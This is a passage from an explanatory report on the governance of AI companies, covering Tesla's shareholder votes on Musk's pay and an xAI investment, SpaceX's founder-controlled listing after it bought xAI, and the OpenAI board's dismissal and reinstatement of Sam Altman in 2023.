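At the same meeting, Stephen Hawk, a shareholder, proposed that Tesla's board authorise an investment in xAI. Tesla already offered xAI's chatbot, Grok, in its cars. Musk would be on both sides of any deal because he was chief executive of Tesla and owned a large part of xAI. The board made no recommendation, and Glass Lewis advised voting against it, arguing that shareholders should not decide such a matter.

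Bloomberg's *Tesla Shareholders Didn't Approve of Investment in Musk's xAI* (2025) reports 1.06 billion votes for investing in xAI, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. Support was 53.6% excluding abstentions, but Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which reduced support to 43.3% and defeated the proposal. More than twice as many shares abstained as on any other item that day.

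The vote was only advisory. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, and said it was buying on the same terms as other investors. The directors did not need shareholders to approve the investment and did not ask them to. The investment became a small stake in SpaceX when SpaceX bought xAI the following month.

Shareholders supported the xAI investment much less strongly than Musk's award, even though Musk stood to benefit from both. Many who trusted him to run Tesla were evidently less willing to have Tesla finance another of his companies.

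### The 2018 award and the independence of the board

In 2018 shareholders approved an earlier award to Musk of options worth up to $55.8 billion if Tesla met a series of ambitious targets, all of which it later met. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued the directors. In January 2024, two weeks after Musk demanded 25% of the votes, Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the award, although 73% of the votes from shareholders without a personal interest had supported it. Tesla (2024) emphasised this support in its campaign to restore the award.

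The court found that Musk had in effect controlled the negotiation. Several of the directors who were supposed to bargain with him had close personal or financial ties to him, and Tesla had not disclosed this to shareholders before they voted. The court also questioned why Musk needed the award, since he already owned more than a fifth of the company and would gain a great deal if its value rose.

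In June 2024, Tesla's shareholders approved Musk's 2018 pay award for a second time and voted to move the company to Texas. Vanguard's *Redomestication and executive pay proposals at Tesla, Inc* (2024) records its support for both. The Court of Chancery refused to reverse its judgment because of the new vote, but in December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. The Supreme Court held that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and awarded the plaintiff one dollar in nominal damages. It did not decide whether the lower court had been right about the board.

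The ruling increased Musk's voting power more in the following year than the 2025 award did. It restored his options on about 304 million shares, and *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that he owned nearly a fifth of Tesla by December 2026. Tesla was then worth about $1.7 trillion, less than the 2025 award's first milestone requires. If Musk earns every tranche of that award and keeps all his shares, he will have about 29% of the votes, more than he asked for.

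Critics argue that the board that negotiated the new award was no more independent than the old one. Musk's brother is a director, and Denholm has earned hundreds of millions of dollars from serving on the board. Brad Lander, then New York City Comptroller (2025), said Musk's "crony board" had given him the "ransom" he wanted. Some investors also objected that the award gave the directors too much discretion to decide whether Musk had met its conditions.

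Musk's assurance that the board could fire him is less reassuring if, as critics argue, the directors depend on him. They might not dismiss him even if he holds only a quarter of the votes. Tesla's board replies that a special committee designed the award with outside legal and pay advisers, and that its targets are very hard to meet.

A shareholder with nine shares could not bring a case like Tornetta's at Tesla today, because the company has adopted the 3% minimum stake that Texas allows for such suits. That stake was worth about $50 billion in December 2026. Shareholders can still vote against directors. At the meeting on 3 December 2026, Denholm won another three-year term with 75.6% of the vote, while Musk received 95.6%, according to Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm* (2026). CalPERS opposed both because it doubted the board's independence from the chief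 executive, while NBIM supported them, as World Journal's *馬斯克股東會暢談AI願景逾一小時 特斯拉、SpaceX世紀合併案不揭底牌* reported.

### Choosing between returns and control

Shane Goodwin, who advised the special committee on governance, argues in *Tesla's vote wasn't about pay* (2026) that Tesla's shareholders used their own judgement about their own money instead of following proxy advisers. They had plenty of information, since both proxy advisers had published their objections and Musk's record, politics and other commitments were well known. Tesla pointed out that the same advisers had opposed his award in 2018, and that its market value had since risen twentyfold.

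The award was also attractive to an investor who cared only about returns. If Musk earned all of it, the new shares would leave existing holders with about 89% of a company worth $8.5 trillion. Their stake would be worth $7.5 trillion, nearly five times what they had in November 2025. If he missed every milestone, they would give up nothing. So it made sense to vote for the award if it improved Tesla's chances even modestly.

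Musk may not have needed more encouragement, which weakens this reasoning. The 413 million shares he already held in a trust would be worth over $900 billion if Tesla's market value reached $8.5 trillion. More shares could not change his financial incentives much, so the main reason to agree was his threat to build AI and robots elsewhere. Investors who took the threat seriously were paying him to keep that work at Tesla, where they would share the profits.

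The vote is good evidence that most of Tesla's shareholders would accept weaker control over a chief executive if they expected him to make the company more valuable. Safety played little part even in the objections of the main opponents, who criticized the award's size, the dilution and the weakness of the board. Before giving Musk more votes, shareholders who strongly preferred caution would probably have asked for some condition on how Tesla tests its robots and cars.

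The vote is weak evidence of how much risk to the public these shareholders would accept for a higher return, because nobody asked them about that. The ballot combined Musk's pay, his voting power and his possible departure in one question. Some supporters may have believed Musk's claim that the robots would be safer under his influence, and reasonably seen their vote as a vote for safety. Others may have thought the robots would never work well enough to be dangerous. Investors in other companies might also answer differently, since few companies have so many shareholders who bought their shares because of one person.

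A separate proposal on how Tesla tests its robots, or on who can stop their release, would have been a better test of shareholders as a check on the company. When shareholders met again in December 2026, the ballot had no shareholder proposals.

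## SpaceX and xAI: a listing in which the founder cannot be outvoted

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought his AI developer xAI on 2 February 2026 and sold shares to the public four months later. Investors who want a say in how xAI builds its Grok models now have to seek it as shareholders of SpaceX. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the price as $135 a share, with trading to start on 12 June. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports that the banks handling the sale also bought all the extra shares offered to them, which brought the total raised to about $86 billion. The listing was the largest in history, and SpaceX put computing power for AI first among its planned uses for the money.

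SpaceX had written Musk's control into its charter before its new shareholders bought their shares, so they had no vote on it, unlike Tesla's other shareholders, who could have refused to give him more votes in 2025.

### Ten votes a share

The terms are in the prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before it sells them shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of it, describes Class A shares with one vote each, which the public could buy, and Class B shares with ten. Musk owns 91.6% of the Class B shares. The widely reported figure of 82.4% for his part of the total vote leaves out the banks' extra shares. Including them gives:

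- Musk's votes: 849 million Class A + (5,219 million Class B × 10) = 53.0 billion
- All votes: 7,464 million Class A + (5,696 million Class B × 10) = 64.4 billion
- Musk's part of the total: 53.0 ÷ 64.4 = 82.3%

Investors who bought $86 billion of shares in the listing received 1% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, by comparison, has about 61% of the votes at Meta.

About 1.3 billion of Musk's Class B shares are performance awards from 2026. Unlike his 2025 award at Tesla, they give him votes before he earns them. To keep 1 billion of them, he must bring SpaceX to market values of up to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on similar market values and on building very large data centres away from Earth. The awards carry about a fifth of all the votes, and without them he would still have 78%.

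The charter also protects Musk's control if he sells shares. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. All shareholders together elect the other three. Musk can currently decide all eight seats, so the separate vote would matter only if he lost his majority of the total vote.

Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares when their owner sells them. If Musk sold every share he owns outright and kept only the unearned awards, he would have 1,302 million Class B shares, or 73% of the class, and others would hold 477 million. His portion of the total vote would fall to about 45%, but he would still choose five of the eight directors. The awards require him to stay employed at SpaceX, and nobody else can dismiss him as chief executive under the charter.

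### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Unlike most boards, SpaceX's cannot dismiss the chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. The pension fund leaders who objected to the listing observed that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed (Fortune, 2026).

Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because controlling shareholders usually rely on their power to replace the board. If Meta's directors, for example, learned that Zuckerberg had ordered the release of a dangerous model, they could dismiss him that day, though he would probably then replace them. If Musk gave such an order, SpaceX's directors could vote to stop the release, but he would still be chief executive and could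 remove the five Class B directors without giving a reason, by signing a written consent. Musk thought Tesla's board should keep the power to fire him if he went "crazy", but SpaceX's board does not have that power.

SpaceX is also a controlled company, which exempts it from Nasdaq's requirement for a board with an independent majority. It had one anyway when it listed, since the board counted five of its eight directors as independent:

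- Ira Ehrenpreis, who is also a director of Tesla
- Steve Jurvetson, a former director of Tesla
- Donald Harrison, an executive at Google
- Randy Glein, a venture capitalist
- Luke Nosek, who co-founded PayPal with Musk and others

Nasdaq's definition of independence mainly concerns employment and business ties with the company. It does not test whether a director would stand up to Musk, who can end any director's service. SpaceX does use the exemption for its committee on pay and nominations, where Antonio Gracias, whom the board does not consider independent, sits with Ehrenpreis and Nosek. The only other committee the company planned at listing was an audit committee, which oversees financial statements and compliance with the law. The whole board oversees other risks, including those from AI.

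SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as highly dependent on Musk and warns investors that he may run competing businesses and need not offer SpaceX opportunities he comes across. SpaceX argues that its takeover protections make a buyer negotiate with the board, which may produce better terms. That is a reasonable argument for making a hostile bid difficult, but not for preventing SpaceX's own directors from dismissing its chief executive.

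### The limits on lawsuits

Shareholders of Alphabet and Meta could not outvote the founders, but they won some changes by suing. SpaceX has made such lawsuits harder at nearly every stage, starting with its choice of Texas law.

Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. A plaintiff must rebut at least one of those presumptions and also prove a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act outside the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A plaintiff who accuses directors of failing to look for dangers, as in a Caremark claim, would have to show that the failure was deliberate misconduct or knowing lawbreaking. That would be difficult if the directors had simply never asked about xAI's safety tests.

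SpaceX also requires a shareholder with such evidence to hold a stake of at least 3% before bringing a derivative suit, the highest minimum that Texas allows.

- Shares needed: 3% × 13,159 million = 395 million
- Cost at the listing price: 395 million × $135 = $53 billion

Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but that would not have helped much at first. Buyers in the listing received only 4.9% of the company, so they would have needed to pool more than 60% of the shares sold. The pension leaders thought that probably only Musk could meet the requirement. Funds run by Gracias also meet it, with about 3.8% of SpaceX, but he is one of the directors likely to be defendants in such a suit.

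A federal district court has already upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, SpaceX told investors, while warning that further challenges were possible.

The bylaws also require shareholders to bring almost every dispute to the Texas Business Court, a specialist state court, and to give up the right to a jury. If a court finally rules that a claim cannot go there, the claim goes to arbitration, where private arbitrators decide it instead of a judge. This matters most for securities fraud claims, such as a claim that the company lied about a product and inflated its share price. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, only federal courts can hear those claims, but SpaceX maintains that the Texas court can hear them too. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the company's lawyers knew about the federal rule and designed the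 clause to send fraud claims to arbitration.

Until recently, the SEC would have resisted such a clause. In September 2025 it announced that mandatory arbitration would no longer prevent it from speeding up a listing, as Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer* explains. The SEC reasoned that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and that its job was to make companies disclose them.

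Any arbitration would take place in Houston. If shareholders bring more than three claims over the same conduct within three years, the later ones must wait until the arbitrators decide the first. Anyone who challenges the result in court must file the papers under seal as far as the law allows. Lawsuits sometimes make a company's internal warnings public, and these rules make that less likely.

The ban on class actions may have more effect than the arbitration clause, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Suppose SpaceX hid a dangerous fault in a Grok model and its shares fell by 20% when the news came out. Someone who had bought 100 shares at the listing price would have lost $2,700, which would not pay for a lawyer, let alone expert witnesses. In a class action, thousands of investors share these costs. SpaceX's shareholders must sue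 individually, although the company may choose to combine their cases. SpaceX concedes in its prospectus that a claim could cost more to bring than the shareholder could recover.

Musk lost a class action of this kind in March 2026, when a California jury found that two statements he made in 2022, while he was buying Twitter, had broken securities law. The verdict benefited a class of investors who had sold Twitter securities over a period of nearly five months. Musk has contested it. SpaceX's bylaws would require each investor in a similar case to bring a separate claim.

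The ban has stronger legal support in arbitration than in court. National Law Review's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that would bar agreements to arbitrate individually. The act does not protect a ban that applies in an ordinary court. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers in July expected a challenge to the whole arrangement, which was still untested, and warned that SpaceX could face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations.

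### Proposals

Texas law also lets a company restrict shareholder proposals. One part of SpaceX's prospectus says a shareholder needs 3% of the voting shares, or $53 billion, to make a proposal, while another part sets the minimum at $1 million of shares or 3%. In both versions, the shareholder must also hold the shares for six months before the meeting and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together have less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet the 67% requirement without soliciting Musk.

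The law professor Manesh (2026), in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, writes that SpaceX has opted out of shareholder proposals altogether, and thinks this may have a more lasting influence than Musk's extra votes. Proposals on AI have won little support at other companies, and Musk would defeat any he opposed at SpaceX. But a proposal still makes a company answer a question in public and shows how many of its other investors are worried.

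### The pension leaders' letter

On 13 May 2026, a month before the listing, the leaders of three of the largest American public pension systems wrote to Musk. They were New York State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, New York City comptroller Mark Levine and CalPERS chief executive Marcie Frost, who together oversaw more than $1 trillion. Relying on press reports about a confidential draft of the company's filing, they said it would create the most "management-favorable" structure ever seen in an American listing of that size, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, a Singaporean news outlet.

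| What the letter asked for | What SpaceX had when it listed |
|---|---|
| One vote per share, or an end to the extra votes within seven years | Ten-vote shares with no fixed time limit |
| A majority-independent board | Five of eight directors independent, by the board's own judgement |
| A chairman who is not the chief executive | Musk in both posts |
| No special protection for Musk against dismissal | Protection kept |
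| No mandatory arbitration | Arbitration kept as a fallback |

The leaders also asked for a meeting with Musk and for independent approval of deals between SpaceX and his other companies. They pointed out that SpaceX had bought xAI before it had any public shareholders or an independent committee to review the price.

The letter doesn't seem to have changed anything. SpaceX did not respond to Reuters' questions, and its public filing about a week later kept the provisions the leaders had opposed. The leaders probably did not bring about the board's independent majority, since all five independent directors had joined by February. On 9 June, three days before trading began, the Council of Institutional Investors sent SpaceX its own objections in a letter posted by the Maryland Comptroller (2026).

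Since then, SpaceX's board has formed a special committee to consider merging with Tesla, which has its own committee, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla's investors can currently outvote Musk. If they received SpaceX stock in a merger, they would lose that ability, because they would presumably get Class A shares. SpaceX's charter reserves new Class B shares for Musk, his family and certain related entities.

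### How index funds came to own the shares

The pension leaders wrote that SpaceX would become an "unavoidable holding" in their portfolios. Much of their money tracks share indexes, so they would have to own SpaceX once those indexes included it, whatever they thought of its charter.

The companies that compile indexes, such as S&P Dow Jones Indices, Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, decide when a new company is eligible, and they have sometimes used this power to defend shareholders' votes. After the social media company Snap went public in 2017 with shares that carried no votes, S&P barred new companies with multi-class shares from the S&P 500, and FTSE Russell began to require that public shareholders hold more than 5% of the votes. MSCI considered giving less weight to shares with weak voting rights, but left its main indexes unchanged and offered separate indexes for this purpose. S&P dropped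 its ban in 2023.

SpaceX would have had trouble meeting FTSE Russell's rule as it stood in 2017, because the shares it sold to the public carried only 1% of the votes. The S&P 500 had long required, among other things, a year of trading and positive earnings. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Nasdaq offered quicker entry to its Nasdaq-100 index. New companies had usually joined at a yearly review in December, but early in 2026 Nasdaq drew up a "fast entry" rule that would let a company join after 15 trading days if it was big enough to rank among the index's 40 largest. Under that rule, a company that started trading on 12 June could join in early July instead of December. Reuters reported that SpaceX had sought early entry.

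The case for quick entry is that an index is supposed to reflect the market, and would do so badly if it left out a company worth $1.8 trillion for six months. Savers in index funds would also miss any gains during that time. But waiting gives investors time to see how a company behaves after it lists and where its share price settles.

After a company joins an index, the number of shares that funds tracking the index must buy usually depends on the company's float, the shares that outsiders can freely trade. SpaceX's float was very small at first. Suppose funds tracking an index own 20% of the float of every company in it, and SpaceX's share price stays at $135.

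- Float of 4.9% of the company: 20% × 639 million = 128 million shares, worth $17 billion
- Float of 50%: 20% × 6,580 million = 1,316 million shares, worth $178 billion

Lock-up agreements stop early investors and staff from selling their shares for a set period after a listing. The float grows as these agreements expire, and about 12.2 billion more shares could reach the market from September onwards. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX*, index funds already owned SpaceX by then, and a quarterly adjustment that month made them buy more. Ehsan points out that this buying was on course to coincide with the unlocking of insiders' shares. Early holders who want to sell will therefore find index funds that have to buy.

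The purchases give the funds hardly any influence. If index funds eventually owned a fifth of SpaceX's Class A shares, they would have 2.3% of the votes.

### The bargaining power of a fund that must buy

Before a listing, investors can normally bargain by refusing to buy. If enough of them dislike the founder's terms, the company has to improve them or accept a lower price. An index fund cannot bargain this way, because it will buy the shares when they enter the index, whatever the charter contains. The company knows this when it writes the charter. Other investors know it too, and may pay more at the listing because they expect the funds to buy from them later.

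This argument is persuasive, but it probably doesn't fully explain SpaceX's terms. Index funds did not have to buy shares in the listing itself. The investors who paid $135 a share chose to, after SpaceX had disclosed Musk's control on the cover of the prospectus. Many evidently thought the company was worth it, as many Tesla shareholders had when they approved Musk's award. If index funds had been free to refuse, SpaceX might have sold its shares on the same terms at a somewhat lower price.

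The pension leaders also had more choice than the word "unavoidable" suggests. A large pension fund can ask its manager to track an index that excludes SpaceX, though its returns may then differ from the market's. If a company makes up 1% of an index and its share price doubles, a fund that left it out falls about one percentage point behind, and its trustees have to explain why. An ordinary saver in a retirement plan rarely has the option to exclude a company.

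Investors who want to bargain as a group would do better to press the index providers, whose customers include the largest fund managers. A rule excluding companies whose boards can't dismiss the chief executive would apply before the listing, when the founder still wants something from investors. S&P's ban of 2017 shows that a provider can do this, but S&P reversed it six years later. Such a rule is hard to keep because an index becomes a poorer guide to the market with each successful company it leaves out.

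Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised the same issue. Its founders also have special voting shares, and an index provider that accepts Musk's ten-vote shares has little reason to reject theirs. Rules on size and float apply regardless of whether special shares protect a founder's power or a company's safety mission. A fund that tracks an index containing both companies must hold each in the proportion the index sets, even if its manager believes one is much more careful than the other.

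## OpenAI, November 2023: a board dismisses the chief executive and is itself replaced

OpenAI's directors, unlike SpaceX's, could dismiss their chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman. No shareholder could overrule the directors or vote them out. Yet within five days they had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

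### A board with no shareholders

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that relied on donations. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, usually only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of those duties. OpenAI's board also chose its own members.

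Donations did not cover the cost of computing power, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary under its control, which sold equity to investors and gave some to staff. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. At that rate, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on the $13 billion it committed. The technology news site GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, doubted in 2019 that the cap was "terribly constraining", since it was larger than 90% of public companies. Investors therefore still had a strong interest in how much money OpenAI made.

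Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. It did have a contractual right to approve "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution, but not the choice of chief executive. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had supplied most of the money, and after its first investment Microsoft had supplied 85% of it.

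By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, an excerpt from his sworn testimony of October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering replacing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several other directors had left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority.

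### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the three independent directors and Sutskever told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. They dismissed Altman at noon the next day. Murati had telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes earlier. In a short public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. Within hours he resigned from the company, as did the head of research and several other researchers.

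Microsoft's first public response was calm. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, told customers that the company had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need". By Saturday evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and they planned to register it on Monday morning.

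Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to keep OpenAI going without Altman, and discussed a merger with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. By Sutskever's account, he opposed the idea and the other directors were much more receptive, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

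In a letter, 743 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Reinstates Sam Altman To Board Of Directors*. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed a letter supporting his return. The independent directors still held three of the four remaining seats, so they could legally have refused.

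By then the directors had little left to bargain with. Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, owned the computers OpenAI ran on, and had offered the staff jobs. It estimated that hiring them all would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million per employee on average, including enough to match their unvested shares. Altman had told an interviewer that June that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft publicly promised to continue the partnership, but if the staff left, it could rebuild most of OpenAI without the nonprofit.

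The dismissal also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares to outside investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites reports that investors were pulling out of the sale and that some considered valuing their OpenAI equity at zero. The sale went ahead three months later at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could have sold them for about $2.8 million. Investors would have found it harder to win a lawsuit against the board, because OpenAI's agreements with them gave its charitable purpose priority over their profits.

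On Tuesday 21 November, Altman negotiated his return while exchanging messages with Microsoft's executives about who should replace the directors. A court released a version of these messages in 2026, and GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reports the names it contains. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, strongly opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

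Altman eventually proposed three directors: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky, but Summers joined anyway. OpenAI announced the new board and Altman's return that night. According to GeekWire, Nadella later testified that Altman's side had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Summers's appointment despite Smith's concern gives the second claim some support. Still, Microsoft, an investor with no formal role in choosing the directors, had advised Altman on who should supervise him.

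### The directors' reasons

The board explained very little to staff and investors in its public statement, and Nadella never got a more specific explanation. In December 2023 Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI did not publish the full report but released a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and that the old board had described its reasons accurately. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without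 conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

Altman had proposed all three members of the new board, including Taylor, who was to handle the investigation. This is a reason to treat the board's statement of full confidence in Altman with some caution, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. The summary also leaves out what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust.

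Much more about the dismissal became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and now owned a competitor. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and several of the directors had to explain under oath why they had dismissed Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that after a trial in 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

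Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave similar testimony, saying the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Both had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from social media. Altman called the release a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

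Sutskever made the most detailed accusations in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. One screenshot concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model Altman had allegedly tried to release without review by an internal safety board. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review took place or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

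Murati's testimony supports the general complaint. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that he said he had not tried to deceive the board and regretted the "misunderstandings".

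Microsoft's executives had a less flattering theory of the directors' motives. Two days after the dismissal, Scott emailed colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Nadella suspected "jealousies". Rivalry may have influenced Sutskever, but it doesn't explain why three directors who did not work at OpenAI agreed with him.

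Altman's first reaction is also disputed. He has said he was going to accept the dismissal until other people fought it. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a New Yorker investigation, thezvi observes that the magazine's account does not support his claim. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The best evidence is that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of a particular unsafe product. Their distrust still mattered for safety, because they did not train or test models themselves and could judge the risks only from what management told them. McCauley testified that the directors were losing confidence in that information when the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

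### Investors and staff against legal control

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, argued soon afterwards that the episode showed how hard it is for a company's legal structure to contain the profit motive. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises two of the five lessons in his *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). One is that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. The other is that, even then, an unusual structure will struggle against what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to give up social aims under market pressure.

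Hart and Zingales had in mind a listed company with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for it, planning to raise profits by polluting more. Each shareholder might prefer a clean company, but one person's decision hardly affects whether the bid succeeds, so most sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs will therefore increase pollution themselves before a bidder arrives. The usual remedy is to give shareholders less power.

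OpenAI's investors had no vote on the board, but the board was still replaced. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains this through "superstakeholders", people and companies who supply something essential and also own a share of future profits. A young company cannot pay the best researchers and a cloud provider entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in equity. Employees who receive only a salary would probably prefer a stable company to a risky one, but those whose shares could be worth millions have more reason to favour fast growth, and AI researchers who lose their jobs can easily find new ones.

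A company can carry on when ordinary investors who dislike a decision complain, or sell if they can find a buyer, but it stops if its researchers and the owner of its computers withdraw together. In this view, OpenAI protected its mission against shareholders but gave a financial stake to the parties best able to override its board.

The chapter considers ways to change these incentives. A company could, for example, give employees more shares if it met safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that employees receive after three years would do little to discourage research whose dangers appear much later. If it could find enough lenders who cared about its mission, a company could also borrow on terms that penalise it for abandoning that mission, and pay its staff in cash.

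### A badly prepared dismissal

Another explanation is that the directors had a defensible case and handled it badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had suggested in his memo that the directors talk to certain people, but knew of no discussion about doing so. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

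The directors could easily have avoided some of this by interviewing the people named in the memo, writing out their reasons, and finding a new chief executive willing to defend the decision. Instead OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification. If the directors could not persuade her, they had little hope of persuading the other employees, who had seen none of the evidence.

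However, the directors had a reason for secrecy. To build support before the vote, they would have had to tell executives, employees or Microsoft, any of whom might have warned Altman. He could then have organised the same opposition before the board acted. A board that depends on a chief executive's staff for information will often have this problem, even if its members are experienced.

Poor preparation may well explain why nearly all the staff opposed the board. If the directors had published a well-documented case and half the employees had stayed, OpenAI might have continued under another chief executive. But the staff's threat to leave was effective because Microsoft had jobs, computers and a licence ready for anyone who left. Sutskever reversed his position because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and called his attempt to save it a "Hail Mary", according to Piedmont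 Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He did not testify that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

It is harder to say how much the staff acted out of self-interest. Their shares gave them a reason to want Altman back, but so did loyalty, confusion and a wish to keep working together. Microsoft was prepared to match their unvested equity, so some might have lost little by moving there. We can't tell these motives apart from a single letter. The superstakeholder argument is therefore more convincing about the power of employees and suppliers than about why they used it. The chapter describes its own account of what happened as speculative.

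Some critics think the board's original power was the greater danger. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, object that companies like OpenAI take money from investors who want profits and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to sacrifice. During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. For a charity with a duty to humanity, that could be true in an extreme case, and Sutskever agreed that he could imagine one. But the directors were asking investors and staff to risk a company worth tens of billions of dollars without having shown them that this was such a case.

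### Influence without votes

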